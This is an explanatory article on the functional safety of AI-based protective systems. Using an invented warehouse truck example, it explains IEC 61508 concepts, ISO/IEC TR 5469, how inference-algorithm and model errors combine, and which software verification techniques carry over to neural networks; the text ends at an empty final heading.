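# Functional safety of AI-based systems: how algorithm and model together determine safety

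## What functional safety asks of a component

Functional safety is the part of a machine's or plant's safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. Examples of such protection are a press that stops when a hand crosses a light beam and a boiler that shuts off its burner when the pressure climbs too high. Engineers first built these systems from relays and later from programmed computers. Some now want to use artificial intelligence for parts of them, for instance to recognise people in camera images. The output of an AI-based function depends on an inference algorithm, which computes the output, and on a model, which holds the system's knowledge of its application. To judge whether such a function is dependable enough to protect someone, engineers use the vocabulary of functional safety, which mostly predates machine learning.

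Most of that vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic functional safety standard, whose current edition is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Committees for machinery and the process industry have derived their own standards from it. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 (TR 5469) applies the concepts of IEC 61508 to AI. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. Its full text is publicly available in an identical Indian adoption, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

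### Risk and the functions that reduce it

IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art. Safety is freedom from any risk above that level, so a safe machine can still hurt someone. A risk that was once tolerable may stop being so when better protection comes on the market.

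A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state of the equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. Stopping a truck before it hits a person and keeping its load from sliding off the back are therefore separate safety functions, and each needs its own evidence.

Engineers reduce risk in three steps, in order of priority. First, they change the design, for example by making a truck lighter or slower. Second, they add barriers and protective devices to reduce the remaining risk. Third, they give users information, such as warnings and instructions, about any risk that is still left. Safety functions belong to the second step, and TR 5469 covers AI only in that step, whether the AI works inside the protective system or helps engineers develop it.

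### The warehouse truck

Annex B.3 of TR 5469 describes an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. The design separates an application domain from a safety domain. Software in the application domain receives tasks by radio from a fleet management system, locates the platform and steers it. The safety domain contains the emergency stop, the protective stop, the speed limit and muting (the deliberate, temporary suspension of a protective function). Of these, only the protective stop uses machine learning.

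The stop begins with cameras around the truck, which send images to a neural network. The network produces a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Ordinary software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene and checks it for a safety violation, such as an object too close to the truck. If the software finds one, it sends a stop signal to the motor. The annex treats only the network and its depth image as machine learning and leaves the rest to existing standards. It also assumes that the safety functions are independent of each other and that the application domain cannot interfere with the safety domain, so a crash of the navigation software should not block the stop.

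In IEC 61508 terms, the truck is the equipment under control and its moving mass is the hazard. The hazardous event occurs when the truck keeps driving towards a person in its path, and the safe state is standstill.

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an offset and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

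y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The results of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights w and offsets b are the network's parameters, and a network that processes images may have millions of them.

Training sets the parameters' values without anyone writing a rule for, say, what a person looks like. For a depth network, developers might collect images together with measured distances. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on these examples, compares its estimates with the measurements and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

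Inference is the use of the network after training. The truck's computer calculates a depth image from each new image, using the parameters that training produced. For AI inside a safety function, the classification scheme in TR 5469 allows training only during development, so a truck in service performs inference but does not keep learning.

### Random and systematic failures

A camera on the truck can fail because its sensor ages or a solder joint cracks. A memory cell can flip from 0 to 1 when a stray particle strikes it. These are random hardware failures. Physical degradation or disturbance causes them, and nobody can predict when one will occur, but their rate across thousands of identical parts is fairly stable. Engineers can estimate that rate, calculate its effect on the whole function, and reduce the effect with duplicate parts and self-tests.

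A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Hardware can fail systematically, for instance when a designer chooses a connector that works loose under vibration. All software failures are systematic because programs do not wear out. A faulty program fails in the same way each time it has the same inputs and internal state. Since every copy is identical, replacing the program with a fresh copy or running two copies side by side does not prevent the failure.

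A software failure may still look random to someone in the warehouse, because the inputs that trigger it arrive at unpredictable moments. It makes sense to speak of the chance that it happens in the next hour, but that chance depends on both the program and its surroundings, and it may change when the truck moves to another building. The flipped memory cell remains a hardware failure even if it corrupts the stored program, because the cause is physical and reloading the program fixes it.

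Errors of the depth network belong in the same category as software errors. If the network estimates that a crouching worker is eight metres away when the actual distance is two metres, it will make the same error on every truck in the fleet, given the same image and parameters, until the developers change something. The direction of the error also matters, because an overestimate can prevent a necessary stop, which is a dangerous failure, whereas an underestimate stops the truck unnecessarily.

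According to TR 5469, functional safety focused on random hardware failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and shifted to systematic failures as software became dominant. Much is now known about how to avoid systematic failures in ordinary software. This knowledge presupposes that software is developed from a specification, whereas machine learning developers work much more from data.

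### Safety integrity levels

The hazard and risk analysis determines how dependable a safety function must be. In this analysis, engineers identify sources of harm and decide how much risk reduction each one needs. For example, if a dangerous overpressure would arise in a plant once every five years, and one explosion every thousand years is tolerable, the shut-off may fail in at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 of the cases in which it is needed.

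IEC 61508 sorts failure targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses two scales because some functions may not be needed for years, while others run continuously. In low demand mode, the function is needed no more than once a year, and the measure is the average probability that it fails on demand. In high demand or continuous mode, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

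| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The shut-off valve with its 0.005 needs SIL 2.

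The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). To see why, suppose a device fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, and failures go unnoticed until a technician tests the device, which happens every T hours. A failure then stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the probability that the device has failed when it is needed is about λT/2. With a yearly test, a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper edge of SIL 2 in the right-hand column, gives a probability of 0.0044, which is within SIL 2 in the left-hand column.

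The truck belongs in the right-hand column, since people may cross its path many times in a shift. If the analysis put its protective stop at SIL 2, the stop would have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation for one truck. A fleet of a hundred trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates half a million hours annually, so at the upper limit of SIL 2 the operator should expect a dangerous failure every two years on average. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the truck's way before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

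### How software earns its level

For random hardware failures, engineers show that they meet the target by adding up the failure rates of the parts and allowing for redundancy and tests. Software usually has no such rate to add. The SIL 3 limit for continuous operation is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which corresponds to one in more than 1,100 years, and a development team cannot observe a program for that long before release.

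IEC 61508 therefore grades software by the way people develop it. The grade is the systematic capability, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. It expresses how much confidence one may have that an element's systematic failures are under sufficient control for the SIL of the same number, as long as those who build it into a system follow its safety manual. (For elements with a long record of use the standard also has a "proven in use" route, which does draw on statistics.)

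Part 3 of the standard, on software, lists techniques for each stage of development. At each level, it marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or makes no recommendation for or against it. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. For example, the standard recommends tests that execute every statement of the program at SIL 1 and highly recommends them from SIL 2. It highly recommends tests that take every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4, it also highly recommends tests that show each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

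The standard has no formula for converting branch coverage into failures per hour. The experts who wrote its tables used their judgement to link the methods to the level, and one can fairly object that a team may follow every line and still ship a dangerous defect. The usual defence is that each technique removes a known kind of mistake and that nobody has a better measure for failures this rare. For AI, the value of the techniques depends largely on whether they still catch mistakes when the behaviour is no longer in the code. Annex A of TR 5469 reviews the tables one by one and finds many of the techniques applicable. However, some, such as coding standards and restrictions on the programming language, suit the software libraries that run a network but are very difficult to apply to the model itself.

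The methods start from a written requirement, so problems can arise before any code exists. "Detect all pedestrians" is hard to turn into such a requirement, and the annex gives the example of a person in a wheelchair. It suggests specifying detection as existing standards for protective sensors do, by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement does not depend on the sensor technology. For the truck, it would specify how accurate the depth image must be without referring to people.

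### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The 2010 edition of Part 3 lists AI as entry 5 of Table A.2, which covers software architecture techniques, under the name "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". At SIL 1, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI at work*, the standard neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. At SIL 2, 3 and 4, the table marks it "not recommended". Their survey of standards also notes that Part 7, which describes the techniques, nevertheless presents AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

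The entry covers only programs that use AI to correct faults in a running system, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. A network that estimates distances from images does not correct faults, so the table, read literally, does not rule out the truck's protective stop. But it does not help the stop's developers either, because the 2010 text does not specify which methods would give a trained network a systematic capability. TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it, and it lists the fault-correction entry as under review.

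A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication but had not replaced the second by mid-November 2026. IEC circulated a draft of Part 3 for a vote in February 2025. A standards catalogue still lists later texts of Parts 1 and 3 as in development, with 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027.

The drafts go beyond the single line on AI in Table A.2 by sorting software into technology classes by how far known methods can show it to be safe. They refer to TR 5469 for details. According to an excerpt from a draft scope on the comment site of BSI, the British standards body, the standard would apply to class I software without additions and to class II software with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is uncertain whether the fault-correction entry survives, since IEC's list of significant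 changes to Part 3 does not mention it. TS 22440 was also incomplete in spring 2026, because its third part, the *Artificial Intelligence* volume of application examples, was still a draft when the comment period closed on 10 April.

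## Algorithm, model and parameters: why safety depends on them together

Suppose the warehouse truck judged distances by a much simpler rule than a neural network. A camera at the front looks forward and slightly down, so the feet of a person nearby appear lower in the image than the feet of a person far away. Software finds the pixel row of the feet, counting from the top of the image, and calculates

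distance in metres = 5.0 − 0.010 × pixel row

Feet in row 360 give an estimated distance of 5.0 − 0.010 × 360 = 1.40 m, and the truck stops whenever the estimate is 1.5 m or less. The example is invented, and with a real camera the relation between row and distance would be a curve, but a straight line is enough to show what "algorithm", "model" and "parameter" can refer to. The rule has a structure (the straight line), two parameters (5.0 and 0.010) and a procedure that multiplies and subtracts. An engineer may have calculated the two parameters from the camera's height and angle, or a training algorithm may have fitted them to measured distances.

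### What the standards call a model

In clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), the "model" computes an output from inputs and parameters, the "parameters" typically represent the knowledge, and the "AI algorithm" generates the parameters during training. The clause concludes that functional safety depends on both the model and its parameters. Many engineers use the terms differently. They say that the algorithm infers and the model holds the knowledge, so the model is something like a data file and the algorithm is the program that reads it.

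TR 5469 does not keep to this usage. It takes its definition of "model" from ISO/IEC 22989, the joint ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI, in which a model is a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a set of data. Under this definition, a model holds knowledge but does not have to compute anything. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that machine-learnt models are only as good as the information behind them, so the word must include the parameters there.

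Even the heading of clause 8.1.2, "Algorithms and models", does not match the pair in the text below it. The heading is older than the published text. It appears in both the old and the revised table of contents in a marked-up draft of 22 September 2023, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), and ISO/IEC kept it in the final draft, which was open for voting from 6 October to 1 December 2023. An earlier version of the clause may have used "algorithm" for the part that computes, but the heading is weak evidence for that.

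The general vocabulary is also ambiguous. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* reproduces ISO's definition of a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. ISO defines a machine learning algorithm as an algorithm that determines the model's parameters from data. In this vocabulary, the algorithm is therefore part of training, as in clause 8.1.2, while "model" can mean either a representation or the thing that infers.

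For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adopts the AI definitions of ISO/IEC 22989 except where they conflict with safety terms. As Skoglund, Warg and colleagues report in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), an AI model under ISO/PAS 8800 is a construct that makes inferences, such as a trained network with its weights and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers). The definition affects which standard applies, because AI models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, whereas a conventional component that prepares their input stays under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The wording may still change, as ISO has marked the 2024 document for revision and is preparing a separate vocabulary, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*.

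Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, trace much of the confusion to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many regulators borrowed. In 2019 the OECD defined a model as a data object that represents the system's environment, and used a separate term, "model interpretation", for deriving an outcome from it. By 2024 the OECD described the model itself as making the inferences. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD widened the term because many modern systems have no explicit representation of their environment. Some learn by trial and error which action to take in which situation, and the OECD wanted to call the resulting input-output function a model too. For neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system adds other components,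 including an interface for inputs and outputs.

| Usage | What computes the output | What holds the knowledge | What produces the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469, clause 8.1.2 | Model | Parameters | AI algorithm |
| ISO/IEC 22989, machine learning terms | Model | Model, with its parameters | Machine learning algorithm |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI model | AI model, with its weights | Training |
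| OECD, 2019 | Model interpretation | Model | Model building |
| OECD, 2024 | Model | Model | Build phase |
| Terms from here on | Inference algorithm | Model (structure and parameters) | Training algorithm |

The differences in terminology can cause misunderstandings between companies. A supplier who has checked the code that evaluates a network may truthfully report, in the terms of clause 8.1.2, that "the model" is correct. A customer who uses the word as ISO/PAS 8800 does will think that the supplier has also checked the weights.

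From here on, "model" means the structure together with the parameter values. The model specifies an exact output for every input; for row 360, the truck's model specifies 1.40 m. The inference algorithm is the procedure, as implemented in software and hardware, that computes this output. The "model" of clause 8.1.2 includes both a structure, which belongs to the model as defined here, and executable code, which belongs to the inference algorithm. An error lies in the inference algorithm if the computed output differs from the one the model specifies, and in the model if the specified output differs from the facts.

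### Three kinds of parameters

Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 compares a "model" without parameters to a software library or a compiler. Such a component contains little knowledge of the application, so the same code could run a network that sorts fruit or one that estimates distances. According to the clause, engineers can often apply the existing principles of IEC 61508 to the integrity of this component and of the logic that translates models and parameters into executable form. The integrity of the parameters is harder to address, and the clause divides them by how people make and check them.

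Engineers can often write parameters by hand for simple structures, such as linear functions and systems of logical rules. The parameters then reflect the engineers' knowledge of the application, and the ordinary safety lifecycle already includes an assessment of that knowledge. For the truck, an engineer would derive the slope of 0.010 from the camera's position, and a colleague would check the derivation.

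A training algorithm can also produce parameters that people analyse. If the algorithm fits a slope of 0.0101 to a thousand measured distances, an engineer can compare that slope with the value calculated from the camera geometry. The clause also describes a less direct route, in which engineers add what they learn from the parameters to general engineering knowledge, which they then use to build another system. In both cases the existing standards can apply once people have validated the knowledge.

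Other learned parameters are too complex to understand, analyse and verify. Neural networks are the usual example, because their internal representations need not correspond to human concepts or reasoning. TR 5469 calls for different ways of assessing risk reduction in such cases and describes this as a major challenge.

The main difference between these cases is whether someone can check the parameters. Whether a person or a machine produced them matters less. A handwritten table of ten thousand numbers with no record of their origin would be hard to defend, while a fitted straight line is easy to inspect. Checking a parameter also requires independent knowledge of the camera or the warehouse. Without it, a person can read a slope of 0.009 but can't tell that it should be 0.010.

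### Does the division hold for other systems?

The straight line divides neatly into algorithm and model. Other kinds of AI are less obliging.

An expert system draws conclusions from rules written by human experts. Its inference engine finds rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the known facts and repeats this until nothing new follows. The rule base is the model and the engine is the inference algorithm. The same engine can be used for a pump or a bank by changing the rules. Suppose one rule sets a truck's speed to 2 m/s when the aisle is clear, and another sets it to 0.5 m/s when the floor is wet. In a clear, wet aisle, both rules apply. An engine that takes the first matching rule may choose 2 m/s, while one that takes the lowest speed will choose 0.5 m/s. The rules therefore don't determine the speed until someone specifies how to resolve such conflicts. That policy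 is part of the model's structure, and the engine has to carry it out correctly.

A lookup table with interpolation relies on a similar hidden assumption. For example, a table might give stopping distances of 0.4 m at 1 m/s and 1.6 m at 2 m/s. Linear interpolation gives 1.0 m at 1.5 m/s, but if stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the correct value is 0.9 m. The entries and the arithmetic are correct, so the error comes from assuming a straight line between the entries, which is again part of the model. This error is on the safe side because the truck leaves too much room, but if the curve bent the other way, it would leave too little.

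Nearest-neighbour classification stores labelled examples and gives each new object the label of the most similar one. The stored examples act as the parameters, and "training" may consist only of saving them. The measure of similarity is part of the structure. If the system records an object's height in metres and its width in centimetres, width will dominate the comparison, and changing the units can change the object's label from "person" to "pallet".

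Clearview AI, an American company, has used this kind of division to defend itself against regulators. It built a face recognition system from up to three billion images, and regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. According to Sun and colleagues, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of embeddings (lists of numbers that describe the faces). Clearview could continue in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law. The company's distinction is reasonable as a description of software, but it does not follow that either component produces a match alone.

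A decision tree consists of a series of questions, such as whether an object is narrower than 0.4 m, and each answer leads to another question or to a result. Developers can compile a learned tree into ordinary if-statements, which leaves no separate parameter file and puts the learned threshold in the source code like any other constant. Implementation errors are still distinct from model errors. Compiling "narrower" as "wider" is an implementation error, whereas learning a threshold of 0.4 m from the data when 0.6 m would have been right is a model error. A test that takes every branch may well expose the reversed comparison if the testers know the expected results, but full branch coverage is no evidence that 0.4 m is a good threshold.

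Convolutional networks pose a more serious problem for the wording of clause 8.1.2 because their structure contains knowledge before training begins. A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, on the assumption that a useful pattern looks much the same wherever it appears. For an image with one brightness value per pixel, a filter with 3 × 3 weights and one offset has 10 parameters. A layer connecting every pixel of a 640 × 480 image to every position of a same-sized output would need about 94 billion weights. The assumption suits many recognition tasks, but it can be wrong. In the truck's simple rule, the position of the feet is the only clue to distance, so a network that discarded position could not learn the rule from any amount of data. The model therefore has to include the structure as well as the parameters.

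The prompt of a large language model, the text that users or developers give it, can also contain knowledge. For example, developers might tell a planning assistant that trucks with tall loads need two metres of clearance. This instruction enters the network as input and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Read literally, Sun and colleagues' definition excludes the prompt from the model because it is neither a trained parameter nor part of the architecture. For a safety assessment, it makes more sense to classify the text by who fixes it and when. A standing instruction that the developers approve before release belongs with the model and needs the same review and version control as a parameter. A driver's question or a new sensor reading is input. Documents that the system looks up are harder to classify, because a fixed, approved manual resembles a set of parameters, while a live feed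 resembles a sensor.

So the division holds in all six cases, but it often does not follow file boundaries, and someone has to decide for each system what counts as the model.

### The argument for joint dependence

Let A be the inference algorithm, M the model and x the input. The truck acts on the output A(M, x). The argument for assessing both the algorithm and the model has three premises.

1. The output depends on both the inference algorithm and the model.
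2. For some inputs in the operating domain, a wrong output defeats the safety function.
3. A fault in either part can cause such an output even if the other part is correct.

It follows that the correctness of one part is not sufficient for the safety function to work.

The invented truck satisfies the third premise. Suppose unrepresentative data lead the training algorithm to a slope of 0.009 instead of 0.010. A person whose feet are in row 360 is really 1.40 m away, but the model specifies 5.0 − 0.009 × 360 = 1.76 m. The processor computes this correctly, and the truck drives on. It doesn't stop until the person's feet reach row 389, when the person is only 1.11 m away.

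Suppose instead that training finds the correct slope, 0.010, but the truck's computer can store parameters only in steps of 0.003. It rounds the slope to 0.009, the nearest value it can store. The estimate is again 1.76 m, and the truck again drives on. (Developers do store the parameters of real networks with fewer digits to save memory and time, but they don't round this coarsely.) This time the model is correct, but the implementation doesn't compute it correctly.

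The two faulty trucks behave identically in every row, so driving tests cannot reveal which fault a truck has, but the faults need different repairs. Better training data would correct the learned slope but would not fix the storage problem, because the computer would round the new value down too.

The conclusion does not require both parts to be perfect. A slope of 0.011 would put the person at 1.04 m, and the truck would stop, though it might also stop needlessly elsewhere. Small errors are harmless when the estimate is far from the threshold. The conclusion also leaves open whether correctness of both parts would be enough for safety.

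### Three objections

Algorithm and model may not always be separable. The compiled decision tree has no visible boundary between them, and developers sometimes train a network while simulating the rounding of its future hardware, so that the parameters compensate for it. Such parameters work well only with a particular way of computing, so a test of them on one computer may not carry over to another. Even if algorithm and model were truly inseparable, safety would still depend on both. Engineers would have to assess them as a whole, and evidence about only one of them would be worth even less.

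In practice, standards do treat some parts of an AI system separately. TR 5469 grades the elements of an AI component individually, so the C++ libraries beneath a neural network can fall under existing standards even if the network itself does not. ISO/PAS 8800 makes a related distinction between malfunctions of an AI system, for which it extends ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies, for which it extends ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality. A processor that multiplies wrongly is malfunctioning, while a network that works as built but misjudges crouching people has a functional insufficiency. This distinction does not exactly match the one between algorithm and model, but it reflects the same experience that a system can work as built and still be unsafe.

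Safety also depends on the sensors and the environment. If a collision tilts the camera so that the feet appear in row 340 instead of row 360, the estimate rises to 1.60 m and the truck does not stop, even though the algorithm and model are unchanged. The environment also determines whether the model is correct. A line whose parameters fit a level floor will be wrong on a ramp. Claims about a model therefore need a stated operating domain, and assessing the safety function requires evidence about its sensors and brakes as well as its algorithm and model.

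The most important objection in practice concerns guards, the separate functions that check or limit the AI part. If a conventional laser scanner stops the truck whenever anything comes within 1.5 m, errors in the camera's estimate may no longer endanger anyone. Premise 2 is then false, because a wrong output does not defeat the safety function. But the guard has to cover every dangerous error. Skoglund and colleagues, who examined an AI-based estimator of the charge in a car battery, note that a monitor must be able to intervene in all failure modes of the component it watches; otherwise that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their monitor uses voltage and temperature to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably, but some concerns, such as an estimate stuck at a plausible value, remain with the AI component. The argument still applies to whatever the guard does not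 cover.

### How the errors add up

The faulty slopes were each large enough to prevent a stop without any help. Errors can also be acceptable individually and dangerous in combination. Let d be the true distance, m the distance that the model specifies and a the distance that the truck's computer actually produces. Then

a − d = (a − m) + (m − d)

The first bracket is the computation error and the second is the model error. Since the size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes,

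|a − d| ≤ |a − m| + |m − d|

The total error is at most the sum of the computation error and the model error, and it equals that sum when both errors have the same direction.

In the earlier example of the person at 1.40 m, if the model overestimates by 0.06 m and the computation is exact, the truck obtains 1.46 m and stops. The result is the same if the model is exact and the computation adds 0.06 m. If both errors occur together, the truck obtains 1.52 m and does not stop.

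This can happen even when both teams are careful. A distance of 1.40 m is 0.10 m below the threshold of 1.5 m, which leaves a margin of 0.10 m for all errors combined. A software team might accept computation errors below 0.08 m, and a data team might set the same limit for the model. The two errors of 0.06 m would each pass, although together they can exceed the margin. The mistake is that each team planned as if it could use the whole margin. They need to divide it between them, for instance 0.03 m for the computation and 0.06 m for the model, with 0.01 m in reserve.

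Alternatively, the designers can move the threshold to 1.52 m, which guarantees a stop for anyone at 1.40 m or closer if the two errors never exceed 0.06 m each. However, underestimates may then stop the truck for people as far away as 1.64 m. The designers must also allow for sensor errors. If the software can misplace the feet by three rows, this adds an error of up to 0.03 m, because each row corresponds to 0.010 m.

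The bound is a worst case, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but relying on that would be unwise. If the model overestimates the distance by 0.20 m and a programming mistake subtracts 0.20 m, the truck obtains the correct 1.40 m and passes its tests at that distance. When a programmer later corrects the mistake, the estimate becomes 1.60 m and the truck no longer stops for this person. Anyone who changes one part of such a system therefore has to recheck the combination, even when the change is an improvement.

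Many AI functions output a category instead of a distance. Errors in categories cannot be added, but errors in the numerical score behind the category can. Suppose the truck recognises a person when the score is at least 0.50, and a good model would give 0.90. A model error that lowers the score to 0.53 does not change the decision, and neither does a computation error that lowers the good model's score by 0.04. Together, the two errors lower the score to 0.49, and the truck no longer includes the person in its list of obstacles.

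To use the bound, engineers need limits for both errors that hold throughout the operating domain. For the computation error, they can evaluate the same model with much more precise arithmetic and compare the results, without knowing the true distances. For the model error, they have to measure true distances in the warehouse. If the model is a straight line and the camera geometry is known, a few measurements and some reasoning can cover all 480 rows. If the model is a neural network that takes whole images as input, they can't measure every case, and the error may be much larger on an untested image.

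## Showing that the inference algorithm computes correctly

If the truck's model specifies 1.76 m for a person who is really 1.40 m away, the inference algorithm is correct when it computes 1.76 m.

Similarly, a compiler works correctly if the machine code it produces does what the program specifies, even if the program itself is flawed. A library function for square roots is correct if it returns square roots. Engineers can write requirements for both without knowing the application, and testers can work out the expected result of each test in advance. The comparison with compilers and libraries in clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 is based on this similarity. Engineers can therefore also write requirements for the inference algorithm, which the methods of IEC 61508 need, though these requirements are often less exact than one would like. The C language has had an international standard since 1990,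 whereas the file formats for neural networks are newer and leave more unspecified.

### From the application graph to the processor

Several layers of software and hardware lie between a trained network and the truck's motor. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists them with example products. The faults in the last column are illustrations.

| Layer | Task | Examples | Possible fault |
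|---|---|---|---|
| Application graph | Connects cameras, network and stop logic | ROS graph | The network receives an old image |
| Machine learning framework | Trains the network and exports it | PyTorch, TensorFlow | The exporter omits a setting |
| Model language | Stores structure and parameters in a file | ONNX, NNEF | Two programs interpret an operation differently |
| Graph compiler | Turns the file into an efficient series of operations | TensorRT, TVM | The compiler drops a step that it wrongly takes for redundant |
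| Libraries | Carry out operations such as convolution | cuDNN, oneDNN | A function mishandles the edge of the image |
| Machine code compiler | Produces processor instructions | GCC, nvcc | The compiler generates a wrong instruction |
| Processor | Executes the instructions | CPU, GPU, FPGA | A memory cell flips |

TR 5469 also arranges these elements in a hierarchy. Developers assess the upper ones, such as the application graph and the machine learning model, against AI-specific properties, and the lower ones, such as machine code, against the properties in IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. It is less clear where the graph compiler belongs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, puts it on the same layer as the machine learning model. The published text, however, gives software that translates a model into executable code as its example of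 an element that existing concepts can handle. The published text's view seems better, because a translation has a defined correct result.

Faults in the model file are easy to overlook. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format that many frameworks can write. An ONNX file contains a network's weights and its graph, whose nodes are operators such as addition or convolution. The ONNX project warns in its security documentation that loading a file does not check it. Developers have to call the checker themselves, and even a file that passes basic validation may contain nodes that violate the specification.

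The operators also change over time. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports that ONNX had gone through 18 numbered operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Fully identifying a calculation therefore requires both the operator's name and the number of the set. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) listed operator set 25 as the tested version for TensorRT on its vehicle computers, up from set 20 in the previous list.

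### Which techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 covers the software techniques of IEC 61508-3 in nineteen tables. Most rows contain one sentence saying that the technique also applies to AI elements, usually without a reason. This makes the annex more useful as a checklist than as an argument, but the reasons are often easy to supply.

Error-detecting codes, for example, can be used unchanged. The truck's computer can calculate a checksum over its stored weights at every start, and this works as well for weights as for instructions. Static resource allocation means that a program reserves all its memory in advance. This suits a network with a fixed input size because the sizes of all intermediate results are known before the first image arrives. Interface testing can show that the network receives images with the right dimensions and colour order. Configuration management and regression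 tests also still apply.

Coding standards, by contrast, help with elements that are independent of the use case, such as NVIDIA's CUDA C++ libraries, but do little for the model. Programmers can avoid recursion and limit pointers in a convolution function, but these rules can't establish whether a weight should be 0.31 or 0.37. According to the annex, some of the rules suit modern object-oriented programming poorly even without AI. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has similar limits. It may find that the convolution function reads beyond the end of an array, but it can't establish whether the weights are correct.

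Other techniques need a new measure or cover less than they do for conventional software. IEC 61508 limits the size of software modules because people make more mistakes in long ones. A short program can run an enormous network, so the annex suggests counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Formal proof is possible for parts of the code but hardly for a whole AI application, because the executable code is too large.

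### Full coverage from one image

Among code coverage metrics, branch coverage loses the most value when a program runs a neural network. Suppose the program calculates each unit of a layer by starting with the offset b, adding each input times its weight in a loop, and outputting the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. It makes only two kinds of decision, whether to continue the loop and whether the sum is negative. In a layer with thousands of units, an ordinary image will usually make some sums negative and others positive. One image is then enough for 100% branch coverage, and would very likely still be enough with random weights.

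In conventional software, a programmer might write one branch for a wet floor and another for a tall load, so an untested branch reveals an untested situation. TR 5469 attributes the efficiency of ordinary software tests to this match between the structure of the problem and that of the code, which most data-driven AI lacks. The truck's network has no branch for crouching people, and whatever distinguishes them from standing people lies in the weights. Branch coverage measures only whether each unit has output both zero and a positive value at least once, but 1,000 units of the kind described above have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of these outputs, many of them perhaps unreachable.

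Coverage is still informative about the library. A convolution function may contain separate code for the edges of an image, and a coverage report will show if no test has reached it. But tests with full coverage can miss errors here too. Suppose the function multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit pixel values and adds the products in a 16-bit register, which can hold values up to 32,767. A weight of 127 times a pixel value of 255 is 32,385, which fits. Two such products add up to 64,770, which typically wraps around to −766, and the unit outputs 0 when it should output a large number. A dark test image can take every branch without causing the overflow. Boundary value analysis, in which testers choose extreme inputs, would expose it, and Annex A lists that technique as applicable.

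### Can a network be stateless?

In Annex A, the entry for stateless software design reads "Not appropriate for AI technology elements". Software is stateless if its output depends only on the current input. This makes testing much easier. Ten images require ten tests of a stateless program, but if the output also depends on the previous image, there are 100 ordered pairs to test.

The annex's conclusion does not fit the truck's depth network. If the network is feed-forward, data pass through its layers once, from input to output. Its weights also stay constant in service. The same image should therefore produce the same depth image, regardless of earlier images.

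The entry does not give a reason. The reason may be that some networks keep learning in service, or that recurrent networks carry information from one time step to the next. Even a recurrent network can be stateless from the outside if every call clears its memory and then passes it a complete series of measurements. A program that tracks people from image to image, however, does need state.

A network designed to be stateless may also acquire state through its implementation. Inference software usually reuses memory, and if it fails to clear a buffer, remnants of one image can enter the calculation for the next. Testers can check for this by running the same images in different orders and comparing the results. Statelessness is a sensible requirement for the truck, and developers should ignore the annex on this point.

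### When the specification is a file

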